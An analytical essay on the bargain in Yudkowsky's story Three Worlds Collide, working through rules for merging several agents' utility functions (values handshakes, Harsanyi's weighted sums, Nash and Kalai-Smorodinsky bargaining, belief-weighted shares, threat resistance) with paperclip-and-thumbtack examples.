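Her sample isn't very good either, since the Lord Pilot, at the same table, has already said no. Even if nine humans in ten would accept, those nine could give up their pain and leave the Pilot with his. Each person can decide this separately, unlike a government's decision to build a road, which outvoted citizens have to live with. The Pilot seems to be owed at least that much. One commenter warned that without that exemption, the deal would lead to war or to the oppression of people who refused. The Lady 3rd could answer that the Pilot's pain hurts her people too, but this is a weak argument for changing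 an unwilling adult, because her species knows how to stop sharing his pain.

The ending in which humanity escapes involves even less consent. The Confessor admits that Akon is sane but anaesthetises him because he would have kept his word to the Superhappies. The crew then returns to Huygens and gives the colony three hours and forty-one minutes' notice, which its president says is too short to evacuate a tenth of the planet's children. When she demands nine hours and threatens to destroy the ship, her own Confessor sedates her. Fifteen billion people therefore have no say in whether leaving humanity alone is worth the deaths of those who can't be evacuated. The Superhappies can also still reach the Babyeaters, and the crew can bear to cut humanity off largely because the Superhappies will still interfere with them.

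Letting individuals choose whether to change has a larger problem, because the dispute is mainly about children. One reader of the third chapter argued that the Superhappies should be free to invite human infants to leave their parents, and expected every infant to accept. Another replied that human children take years to become able to consent to anything like this, and asked what should be done about the pain they feel when they are a few months old.

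Babyeater children can talk, and they run away to avoid being eaten, so helping them escape would be easy to justify. But the Master of Fandom asks what happens when they grow up, and nobody has a good answer. The Lord Pilot suggests altering the species to bear one child at a time, and the psychologist says that such adults would loathe themselves for being unable to eat babies. A rescued child will come to want what its parents wanted unless somebody intervenes before it grows up. Its rescuers can let it eat the next generation, restrain it for life, or change its values while it is young. They can't decide by asking what the child will want as an adult, because that depends on whether they change its values.

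## Combining several goals into one utility function

The Lady 3rd talks about combining utility functions, but she presents a list of concessions and gives no rule for turning three utility functions into one. Several writers on superintelligence have looked for such a rule, since AI systems with explicit goals might be able to apply it to themselves.

### The values handshake

Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed*, a blog post published on April Fools' Day 2018, uses game theory to argue for something very like God. One step in the argument is the values handshake. In its example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs expand until they meet.

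The two AIs could fight, but Alexander thinks they would have good reasons not to. The loser might be wiped out. Both sides would build weapons with resources they could have turned into clips or tacks, and the winner might be too weak afterwards to face anyone else. A losing superintelligence might also destroy what they were fighting over, perhaps by destroying the universe. The human crew in the story have a smaller version of this option once their engineer learns how to explode a star. And if both AIs can predict who would win, they would learn nothing new by fighting.

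An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants tacks could avoid a war by signing a treaty that gave each half the universe. Alexander argues that superintelligences that trusted each other could do better by merging. Suppose both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Each then replaces its own programming with that of an agreed successor, which tries to fill the universe with clips and tacks "in a 60-40 mix". The successor can put every resource to its best use without negotiating, and any third party faces a single opponent.

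He then applies the idea to superintelligences in separate universes, which could not communicate but might predict one another well enough to strike bargains. One might spare a small civilisation in exchange for another turning an uninhabited star into paperclips. Merging values once would take less effort than working out every bargain, so he expects all of them to end up sharing an average of their values.

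Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on the post, raises two doubts about the universal merger. Two superintelligences might merge only with each other. Many superintelligences might also have badly programmed goals, which would make the shared values look alien to us. The page adds that shared values wouldn't make every universe look the same, because they could include instructions such as "if your universe has this resource, do that".

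Wei Dai discussed merging in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message sent to the SL4 mailing list in July, about six months before *Three Worlds Collide*. The message compared cooperating AIs to corporations. Two firms can trade, but then they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged firm must keep managers and staff working for the owners. AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, checking it once during construction, and handing over everything they have. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one in this way.

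For minds that cannot merge, Dai suggested that each could modify itself to maximise the same combined utility function, if somebody could enforce the agreement. Of these proposals, this is the closest to what the Superhappies offer. The similarity doesn't show that Yudkowsky took the idea from Dai. Dai wrote before the story existed, and Alexander's post never mentions it. People thinking about very different minds with a lot to gain from cooperating could easily have come up with merging independently.

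### Why the utilities are added

Dai's successor maximises a weighted average, which for this purpose is the same as a weighted sum: multiply each party's utility by a fixed number, its weight, and add up the results. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this rule in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem starts from these assumptions:

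- Each member of a group ranks risky options by expected utility.
- The group as a whole also ranks them by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- The group and its members all use the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, give or take a constant that never affects a choice. With two members it is

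U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

If the group must also side with any member who has a preference when nobody else minds, every weight can be positive.

These mild assumptions rule out every other formula, including multiplying the members' utilities. Suppose a group that uses this formula has one star to give to either the paperclip AI or the thumbtack AI. The AI that gets the star has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0. A fair coin toss gives each AI an expected utility of ½. Now suppose another option gives each of them ½ for certain. Neither AI cares whether it gets the coin toss or the certain half, so the group shouldn't care either. But the group scores both results of the toss at 0, and therefore the toss itself at 0, while it scores the certain option at ¼, so it prefers the certain option even though neither member does.

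A weighted sum never does this, because averaging over chances and adding up over members give the same total in either order.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, reach the same formula by asking which policies are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available policy is a Pareto improvement on them. Each available policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, with the paperclip AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the thumbtack AI's on the vertical axis. The AIs can choose between two policies at random, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the region of available points has no dents. This means a ruler can be laid against the region's upper right edge at any Pareto-optimal point. The ruler's slope shows how much one AI has to lose at that point for the other to gain a little, and weights that match the slope give that point the highest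 weighted sum of any available.

So if two AIs have the same beliefs and refuse to waste anything, they will choose a policy that maximises some weighted sum of their utility functions. (A weight of zero needs care, because a successor that ignored one party could waste things that only that party wanted.) The argument doesn't determine the weights, and Alexander takes his from the odds of winning a war.

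### Regions that suit different goals

Suppose the universe consists of two equal regions. Region A can make 100 clips or 20 tacks, and region B can make 20 clips or 100 tacks. Either region can be divided.

| | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Each AI uses half of each region** | 60 | 60 |
| **Region A makes clips, region B makes tacks** | 100 | 100 |
| **The paperclip AI takes everything** | 120 | 0 |
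| **The thumbtack AI takes everything** | 0 | 120 |

A successor with weights of 0.6 for clips and 0.4 for tacks chooses what to make in each region separately. Region A is worth 60 if used for clips and 8 if used for tacks. Region B is worth 12 if used for clips and 40 if used for tacks. The successor therefore makes 100 clips in A and 100 tacks in B. In a war that the paperclip AI had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would have expected only 72 clips and the thumbtack AI only 48 tacks, even if the fighting destroyed nothing.

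But the AIs don't have to merge to get this result. Under a treaty that split both regions down the middle, the paperclip AI could swap its half of region B for the other AI's half of region A, and each would then make 100. The additional 40 clips and 40 tacks come from specialising, which trade also makes possible. Compared with trading, merging saves the work of finding out what each region is good for, agreeing on terms and making sure that both sides hand over what they promised. That work is trivial for two regions but might be considerable for billions of stars, each slightly different from the next, and Dai's comparison with corporations is most useful in that case.

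The example also shows that the weights only loosely determine the results. The successor makes 100 of each although its weights are 60-40, and it would do the same with any weight on clips between one sixth and five sixths. To get a literal 60-40 mix, it would have to use part of region B for clips, which would give about 106 clips and 71 tacks. The paperclip AI would gain 6 clips and the thumbtack AI would lose 29 tacks. This mix wastes no resources, since making more tacks would mean making fewer clips, but the thumbtack AI would have good reason to object to losing so many tacks just to make the output match the weights.

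### One resource and the missing 40 per cent

Now suppose there is only one resource, and every unit of it is equally good for clips and tacks. Let x be the share that becomes clips. If each AI cares only about how much of its product there is, and values the last item as highly as the first, the successor maximises

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This keeps rising as x rises, so the successor turns everything into clips, and it would do the same with weights of 51 and 49. A thumbtack AI that agreed to this merger would get no thumbtacks, so it would do better to take its 40 per cent chance of winning a war.

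The result changes if each further unit matters less than the one before. With logarithmic utilities, doubling a party's share is always worth the same to it, whether from 1 per cent to 2 or from 40 to 80. The successor then maximises

0.6 log x + 0.4 log(1 − x).

At the best split, moving a little more of the resource to clips gains as much as it loses, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x). This gives x = 0.6, so clips get 60 per cent of the resource. With square roots instead of logarithms, they get about 69 per cent.

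| How each AI values its share | Clips' share, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 100% |
| By its square root | 69% |
| By its logarithm | 60% |

"A 60-40 mix" can mean weights of 60 and 40, or that 60 per cent of the resource goes to clips. The two coincide only when the parties' utilities are logarithmic. The paperclip maximiser in most thought experiments does not have logarithmic utility, because it values each additional clip as much as the last.

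Giving the successor logarithmic utilities would make it split the resource 60-40, but it would also change its attitude to risk. Suppose it can take a gamble with an even chance of tripling the resource or destroying nine tenths of it. On average the resource grows by 55 per cent, so its two makers would both want to take the gamble if they value each extra clip or tack as much as the last. The logarithmic successor refuses, because losing nine tenths would lower its utility much more than tripling would raise it. It therefore turns down an improvement that both makers want, which the merger was meant to prevent.

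Equal weights don't determine the split either. The sum is then ½ for every split, so the successor has no preference between 60-40 and 90-10. Its makers could add an instruction to choose 60-40. Without one, if tacks turned out to take slightly fewer resources to make, the successor would turn everything into tacks.

This is less of a problem in a varied universe. If there are many regions, ranging gradually from those best suited to clips to those best suited to tacks, a small change in the weights switches only the few regions near the middle. A weighted sum is a reasonable way to merge when the resources differ a lot. It works worst when they are interchangeable, which is also when the AIs have least to gain from merging, since they could divide everything 60-40 instead.

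### Lotteries

Another way to give each AI its share is to draw lots. The AIs could arrange a 60 per cent chance of building a successor that cares only about clips and a 40 per cent chance of building one that cares only about tacks. With the interchangeable resource, AIs that value every item equally rate this lottery just as highly as a 60-40 division. The lottery also gives them the same odds as a war would, without the damage.

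In some cases a lottery is the only deal that both sides will accept. Dai gives an example in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). A paperclip AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A staple AI has the same kind of goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and if they split the universe equally, both fail. A successor that adds up their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the worse chance foresees this and refuses to merge. Dai argues that it should agree only if the merger gives it something close to an even chance.

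An agent that maximises expected utility can't satisfy that condition by preferring the coin toss, because it never rates a gamble above the gamble's best possible result. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an irrational one. He also concluded that the usual definition of rationality, designed for individuals, might be too narrow for agents that act for groups.

This seems too pessimistic, because the two AIs can toss the coin before they build anything and then build an ordinary maximiser of paperclips or of staples. Harsanyi's formula also still applies. If paperclips would succeed with probability 0.9 and staples with probability 0.8, then weighting paperclips to staples in the ratio 8 to 9 gives the two goals equal expected value, and a coin toss between them is as good as any other choice. The formula cannot express a preference for the coin toss on grounds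 of fairness, so the parties have to supply that preference when they make the deal.

If a values handshake uses a lottery, one side's goal disappears completely. AIs with logarithmic utilities would strongly object to such a lottery, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The group that multiplied utilities earlier failed because it did so after the coin had landed. It could instead multiply each party's expected utility, calculated before the toss. If whichever goal is chosen is sure to succeed, a fair coin toss gives each of Dai's two AIs an expected utility of ½, for a product of ¼. Choosing paperclips or staples outright gives a product of 0, so the coin toss ranks higher under this rule, and it does so because it is fair.

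The mathematician John Nash proposed this kind of rule for two bargainers in 1950. He measured each side's gain from a zero point, called the disagreement point, and chose the deal that maximises the product of the gains. A version with unequal weights raises each gain to the power of its party's weight. If each AI's zero point is getting none of the interchangeable resource, the rule maximises x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share of the AI with weight 0.6. This product is largest when x is 0.6, so AIs that value every item equally get a 60-40 division, which the weighted sum would not give them.

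Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, recommends Nash's rule as the default way to combine utility functions when nobody knows how to compare one person's utility with another's. Multiplying someone's utility function by a thousand doesn't change their preferences, but it gives them a thousand times the weight in a sum of utilities. In Garrabrant's example, Cookie Monster gets a huge amount of utility from every cookie, so maximizing the sum gives him almost everything. Raising the lowest utility as far as possible has the opposite weakness. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit, so this rule gives him almost everything.

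Neither of them can gain an advantage by inflating their own utilities if the rule multiplies the utilities together. Multiplying Cookie Monster's numbers by a huge number multiplies every option's score by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. The rule still needs a zero point for each person, and moving the zero points can change which option ranks highest.

Garrabrant also shows that multiplying and adding utilities can pick the same option. He gives each person a zero point and a weight, which he thinks of as the chance of turning out to be that person. If the options allow everyone to do better than zero, he finds the option that Nash's rule picks and rescales the utilities so that everyone gets exactly 1 there. On the new scales, that option also maximises the weighted sum and gives the worst-off person as much as possible. This is because, near the point where everyone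 has 1, a small change moves the sum and the logarithm of the product at the same rate. If mixing in another option could raise the sum, it would also raise the product, which is already at its maximum.

The clips and tacks make this easy to check. At the 60-40 division the AIs get 0.6 and 0.4, so rescaling means dividing the paperclip AI's utility by 0.6 and the thumbtack AI's by 0.4. The weighted sum becomes

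0.6 × (x/0.6) + 0.4 × ((1 − x)/0.4) = 1,

whatever x is. The 60-40 division does maximise a weighted sum, but so does every other division. Nash's rule picks one of them.

When chance settles part of the outcome before the choice, merged AIs that multiply the two parties' expected gains can end up wanting to drop their own plan. Suppose they are travelling towards a star that is equally likely to be either of two kinds. With the first kind, they can only make 10 clips. With the second, they can make either 5 clips and 2 tacks or 2 clips and 3 tacks. Giving both parties equal weight, they choose the plan with the highest product of expected clips and expected tacks. Planning to make 5 clips and 2 tacks gives averages of 7.5 clips and 1 tack, with a product of 7.5. Planning to make 2 clips and 3 tacks gives averages of 6 clips and 1.5 tacks, with a product of 9, so they choose that plan. If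 they arrive and find the second kind of star, they multiply again. Now 5 clips and 2 tacks gives a product of 10, while 2 clips and 3 tacks gives only 6, so they want to switch.

A defender of the product rule can reply that the parties should stick to the plan, since the paperclip side has already had its chance of 10 clips. This is reasonable, but they can do so without multiplying. If the successor counts each tack as worth four clips, 2 clips and 3 tacks score 14, while 5 clips and 2 tacks score 13, both before and after it reaches the star. It looks better to use the product rule once, when the parties merge, to choose the weights and settle any ties, and to let the successor add after that.

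*unpacking geometric rationality*, written three years after Garrabrant's series to explain it, rebuilds his kind of agent from small pieces because its author found the original hard to follow. The basic choice is still between adding and multiplying.

### Parties with different beliefs

So far the two AIs have agreed about the facts. When they disagree, a weighted sum of their utility functions can fail even if the weights are fair and the resources are varied.

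In Dai's example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and each values the contents at 3. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different combinations. Acting separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its combination, which is more than 2, so it goes ahead. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each combination a 45 per cent chance of being right. Trying one is then worth only 1.35 units, so the merged AI doesn't try either one. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge.

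Critch and Russell found a rule that handles such cases. Critch had described the same shift in priorities earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

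If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to half a cake, although they can't both be right about the colour.

No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one third and two thirds, it always cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds, it always gives Alice the whole cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, it is indifferent between two of these options, but it still can't give both Alice and Bob 27.

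The robot has to let its weights change. Under the rule Critch and Russell derive, it uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well each action would serve Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it would serve Bob. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, well above the two thirds she needs, so she gets the cake.

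In general, after observations o, the robot chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂],

where P₁(o) is the probability that party 1 gave to those observations in advance, allowing for what the robot itself had done, and E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 would now expect from the action. The arithmetic is the same as for updating the probabilities of two rival theories, except that the result is how much each party counts. If the parties had the same beliefs all along, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

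In the handshake, this means that the successor may only start with 60-40 weights. Suppose it surveys a galaxy and sees something that the paperclip AI had considered 80 per cent likely and the thumbtack AI only 30 per cent likely. The weights become 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 80-20. After enough such observations, the successor might hardly care about thumbtacks. Both AIs would have agreed to this beforehand, because each expected its own predictions to be more accurate.

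The successor could also handle Dai's safe by spending a dollar on each guess and devoting the contents to the goals of whichever parent had the right combination. Each parent would then expect 2.7, as it would have alone.

This all depends on Critch and Russell's assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and don't want to revise their own beliefs any further. That describes plenty of people and governments, and Critch's main motive was to make a jointly owned AI attractive enough that rival nations would share one instead of racing to build their own. It is less clear that two superintelligences would still disagree after pooling their evidence, though they might if they started from different assumptions about what is likely.

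A party that loses the bet may also want to pull out. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets have been settled. Bob, for example, might change his mind if his plate is empty. After a complete handshake, the parent AIs no longer exist, so they can't pull out.

### One successor or three altered species

The offer would leave three species with three utility functions, however similar, whereas a handshake leaves one agent. For instance, the Superhappies would still refuse to lie, but the terms don't require humans to stop lying. The offer therefore falls short even of Dai's suggestion for minds that can't merge, in which everyone ends up maximising the same thing. The three species could still disagree about what to do with a star, and would have to settle it by trade or treaty.

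The three species also wouldn't specialise as a single successor would. In the example with two regions, the successor makes clips where clips take fewer resources and tacks where tacks do. The Lady 3rd wants nearly everyone to do nearly everything: all three species would eat infants, and all three would live without pain. This seems like using half of each region for each product. A successor that simply counted eaten infants might leave the whole practice to the Babyeaters, who are good at it, and leave the humans to make art.

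Specialising in this way would be an improvement if the Babyeaters wanted only as much eating as possible, because it would then make no difference which species did it. But they also want converts, and eating more infants at home wouldn't win any. The Superhappies want pain to end in every species. When a party cares about how everyone lives, spreading a value across all three species can be the most efficient way to satisfy that party.

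The offer also has a different aim from Harsanyi's group or Dai's successor, since the Lady 3rd wants to satisfice rather than maximise a total. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs are satisficers of a sort, because each wants 60 per cent of the universe and gains nothing from a larger share. They conflict only because two shares of 60 per cent don't fit into one universe. If each had wanted 40 per cent, a successor with any positive weights would have satisfied both fully.

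The Superhappies' own demands look like limits of this kind. No child who can suffer may be eaten, and the Superhappies' total pleasure must not fall significantly. A weighted sum would instead weigh a Babyeater child's suffering against other goals, and would let the eating continue if it mattered enough to the adults. The Lady 3rd never says what would justify that suffering, though she does let children go on dying while Akon decides.

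## How much weight each party's goals receive

The Lady 3rd doesn't say how much each species' values should count. Her terms must imply some weighting, because she asks a great deal of humans and Babyeaters and rather less of her own people. Two superintelligences building a joint successor would need numerical weights. By Harsanyi's theorem, the successor should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so they would have to choose them.

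Some invented utilities show how much depends on this.

| | Babyeaters | Humans | Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three left alone** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **The offer** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Superhappy values imposed** | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The humans' best score is only 0.5 because the three outcomes don't include the one they would like most, a rescue of the Babyeater children with no change to themselves.

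### What the offer replaces

If the alternative is that everyone goes home, the Babyeaters lose 0.6 under the offer and the humans lose 0.1, while the Superhappies gain 0.8. If the alternative is that the Superhappies impose their values, the Babyeaters gain 0.4 and the humans gain 0.3, while the Superhappies lose 0.2. The offer therefore isn't a Pareto improvement on either alternative. Akon compares it mainly with imposition and finds it civilised, while the Lord Pilot compares it with being left alone and rejects it.

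The Superhappies seem to give up 0.2 for nothing by making the offer instead of choosing imposition. They might do so because they care about fairness, but then the table misstates their preferences, since a utility function is supposed to include everything an agent cares about. If bullying two other species bothered the Superhappies enough to lower the value of imposition by 0.3, they would rate it at 0.7, and the offer would be better than imposition for all three species.

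They might also want to avoid the harm a fight would do. Suppose that refusing the offer means war, that the Superhappies impose their values if they win, and that everyone is left alone if they lose. If the Superhappies have a 70 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 to them, 0.22 to the humans and 0.3 to the Babyeaters, so all three prefer the offer. They all prefer it at any chance between 60 and 80 per cent. Below 60 per cent, the Babyeaters would rather fight, and above 80 per cent, the Superhappies would.

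The crew puts the Superhappies' chances far above 80 per cent, at least until the engineer speaks up. But Akon assumes in *Three Worlds Decide* that both alien species already know how to destroy stars and have had the sense not to. Caution might therefore have led the Superhappies to be polite to humans, but the Babyeaters knew the same physics and the Superhappies destroyed their ship anyway. The Superhappies also still plan to adopt some Babyeater values after the Babyeaters have refused the bargain and can no longer negotiate, which fairness explains better than prudence.

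### Putting three species on one scale

The offer does have the highest total across the three columns, at 1.6, compared with 1.5 if everyone is left alone and 1.1 if the Superhappies impose their values. But tripling every number in the human column would leave the preferences it represents unchanged. The totals would then be 2.4 for the offer, 2.5 for leaving everyone alone and 1.3 for imposing Superhappy values, so leaving everyone alone would win. Any multiplier above 2 reverses the result.

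The humans' choices can't determine which multiplier is right, because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. The choice of zero doesn't affect how the totals rank, since adding a constant to a column changes every total by the same amount.

One remedy is to set every party's scale by the same rule. *Range normalisation* sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The Babyeaters' and Superhappies' scores already span that range. The humans' scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 become 0, 0.75 and 1, and the totals become 2.00 for leaving everyone alone, 1.95 for the offer and 1.00 for imposition.

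This result depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose the list also includes the humans' favourite outcome, in which the Superhappies rescue the children and leave humanity as it is, and that this is worth 0 to the Babyeaters, 1.0 to the humans and 0.5 to the Superhappies. The human range now runs from 0.1 to 1.0, which shrinks the difference between being left alone and accepting the offer. The new totals are 1.44 for leaving everyone alone, 1.53 for the offer, 1.00 for imposition and 1.50 for the rescue. The rescue doesn't win, but adding it to the list makes the offer win. A party that understood this would therefore have a reason to propose more outcomes.

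Range normalisation also rewards lying. With the original three outcomes, the Superhappies could claim that the offer is as good for them as imposition. The offer's total would rise from 1.95 to 2.15, and they would get the offer instead of being left alone. The humans could respond by claiming that the offer is as bad for them as imposition, which would lower its total to 1.40. If everyone bargains this way, each party will give 1 to every outcome above some cut-off and 0 to the rest. This amounts to approval voting, in which voters tick as many options as they like, and it discards all information about how much anyone cares.

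*Variance normalisation* divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. It takes all of a party's utilities into account, while range normalisation uses only the highest and lowest. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued for variance normalisation in 2013. If a party moves its utilities towards the extremes, their standard deviation rises, so they are divided by a larger number. If the three outcomes count as equally likely, the totals are 5.38 for leaving everyone alone, 5.18 for the offer and 2.90 for imposition.

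In this example, the method doesn't remove the incentive to lie, though some of its supporters hope that it does. If the Superhappies again claim that the offer is as good as imposition, the total for the offer rises to 5.45, and they get their way. The lie gains them less than it did before, and they need to know the other columns fairly well to be sure it will work. No choice of scale could remove the incentive entirely. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting method with at least three possible results and no element of chance will sometimes reward a dishonest voter, unless one voter decides everything.

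Variance normalisation also depends on the probability assigned to each outcome. Species that disagree about these probabilities will disagree about how to scale their utilities, and a species could change its own standard deviation by listing five slightly different versions of the offer as separate outcomes.

### Two bargaining rules

Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, doesn't need a common scale. Nash showed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) that only this rule satisfies four conditions. No party could do better than under the chosen outcome without another doing worse. Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the outcome. Parties in identical positions are treated identically. Finally, removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice, which is the condition that range normalisation failed.

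The rule's recommendation for the three species depends almost entirely on the disagreement point. If all three will be left alone without a deal, the Babyeaters already get 1.0 and can't do better, so the rule leaves everyone alone. If the Superhappies are certain to impose their values, they are the ones who already get 1.0, and the rule gives them what they want. If refusing means a war that the Superhappies have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the gains from the offer are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.1, and Nash's rule picks that offer, even if the parties may also choose a lottery over the three outcomes. The Lady 3rd's terms could therefore be a textbook bargain between species whose strengths are not too unequal, but the crew's estimates suggest that these species are very unequal.

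Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each party receives the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point.

The two rules give different results when one party can't use very much. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are dividing one unit of metal, that each gets nothing if they fail to agree, and that the paperclip AI has no use for more than half of it. Nash's rule gives each of them half, because an equal split maximizes the product of their shares and is within the paperclip AI's limit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the metal in proportion to the most each could gain, which is half a unit for the paperclip AI and a full unit for the thumbtack AI, so they get one third and two thirds. Many people would find it unfair that the paperclip AI gets less because it can use less.

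Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that under Nash's rule, a party can lose by having better opportunities. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI can get a utility of 0.75 each, give everything to one of them for a utility of 1, or choose a lottery over these outcomes. Nash's rule gives them 0.75 each. Now suppose a new technology lets the paperclip AI have 1 while the thumbtack AI has 0.7. With lotteries, the thumbtack AI can now get more than before at every level of utility above 0 for the paperclip AI. Yet Nash's rule selects the new outcome, which cuts the thumbtack AI's utility from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them about 0.77.

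Under Nash's rule, a party can't gain by multiplying all its numbers by the same amount, but it can still gain by lying about their relative sizes. If two AIs divide a unit of metal, and the value of a share is proportional to its size for the first AI and to the square root of its size for the second, Nash's rule gives the second only a third. The second AI gets half of what it wants from the first quarter of the metal, so it has less reason to hold out for the rest. It would get half the metal if it pretended to value every gram equally, so an easily satisfied agent probably has a reason to hide that it is.

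### A weapon that nobody uses

The dependence on a disagreement point has a worse consequence. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of some resource, and each values it in proportion to its share. If they get dA and dB without a deal, Nash's rule gives A

(1 + dA − dB)/2

and gives B the rest. Each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal saves. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer here.

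Say A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resource. A then expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The deal saves the 0.20 that the war would have destroyed. If they split that equally, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42.

Now B builds a weapon so destructive that a war would leave each side with only 0.20. This makes war worse for both sides, but more so for A. A's share of the deal falls to 0.50 and B's rises to 0.50, so B gains 0.08 without ever firing the weapon.

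B would gain from building the weapon even if that used up some of the resource. As long as it uses less than 0.16 of the total, B ends up with more than 0.42. A has the same incentive to arm. If each uses 0.05, and A's own weapon restores its old lead of 0.16 at the disagreement point, A gets 0.53 and B gets 0.37, so both are worse off than if neither had armed. With perfect foresight, they could avoid this waste by settling immediately on the terms that the weapons would have produced, but the larger share would still go to whichever side could do more damage.

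A could instead decide in advance how to treat demands that it considers unfair. Yudkowsky suggested such a policy in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. A accepts an unfair demand often enough that some deals still happen, but not so often that B gains by making it. If A thinks that 0.42 is B's fair share and B demands 0.50, A can accept with a probability just under 73 per cent. B then expects slightly less than 0.42, because A refuses more than a quarter of the time and B then gets only 0.20. B would therefore do better to ask for its fair share. If B makes the unfair demand anyway, A also loses, since its average falls to about 0.42 too. The policy is meant to deter B from making the demand, so B must know about it and believe that A will stick to it.

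Threat-resistant rules try to address this problem by changing how the disagreement point is chosen. If there were no bargaining to influence, B wouldn't use a weapon that cuts its own payoff from 0.32 to 0.20. A rule that counts only what B would do in that case therefore leaves the disagreement payoffs at 0.48 and 0.32, and A still gets 0.58. The best-known rule of this kind is probably the ROSE value, which a writer using the name Diffractor proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2022.

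A commenter on the post *Combining individual preference utility functions* describes another rule with the same aim. The rule scores each party's favourite outcome as 0 and scales that party's other scores so that it would lose 1 point on average if a randomly chosen party picked the outcome. It then adds up the parties' scores. Two of the three species in the earlier table would choose to be left alone and one would choose imposition. Leaving everyone alone has the highest total, −1.5, compared with −2.85 for the offer and −6 for imposition.

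An outcome that is terrible for everybody is nobody's favourite, so a party can't change the scales by adding one to the list. This removes the incentive to make threats. However, the commenter admits that the rule has sudden jumps, where a tiny change in someone's preferences changes the result a lot. The commenter also admits that it has far fewer good properties than the ROSE value, although it doesn't require *transferable utility*, meaning utility that one party can hand to another without loss. In the example of A and B dividing one unit of resource, the rule scores every division at −2, so it doesn't choose between them.

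Safe Pareto improvements have the more modest aim of making failed threats less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider owners who send representatives to play a game for them. The owners can't predict how they will play, but can tell the representatives to play a different game with milder outcomes, chosen so that every owner does at least as well as in the original game, whatever the representatives do.

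For A and B, this could mean agreeing that B will fire a blank wherever it would have fired the weapon, and that A's negotiator will take the blank as seriously as the real thing. Suppose talks fail one time in ten. With a real weapon, each side averages 0.47. If the blank leaves A with 0.48 and B with 0.32 when talks fail, A averages 0.498 and B 0.482.

Both sides gain, so neither has a reason to object. But B still gets 0.50 whenever the talks succeed, because the agreement deliberately leaves its leverage intact. The agreement may even make threats more attractive to B, since B no longer has to fear being harmed by its own weapon. Safe Pareto improvements are therefore better used alongside threat-resistant rules than in place of them.

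Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended the idea in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies promises that the other side can check afterwards by observing what happened. The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. The paper shows that in some settings an efficient method will find a safe improvement, while in others it is computationally hard to tell whether one exists.

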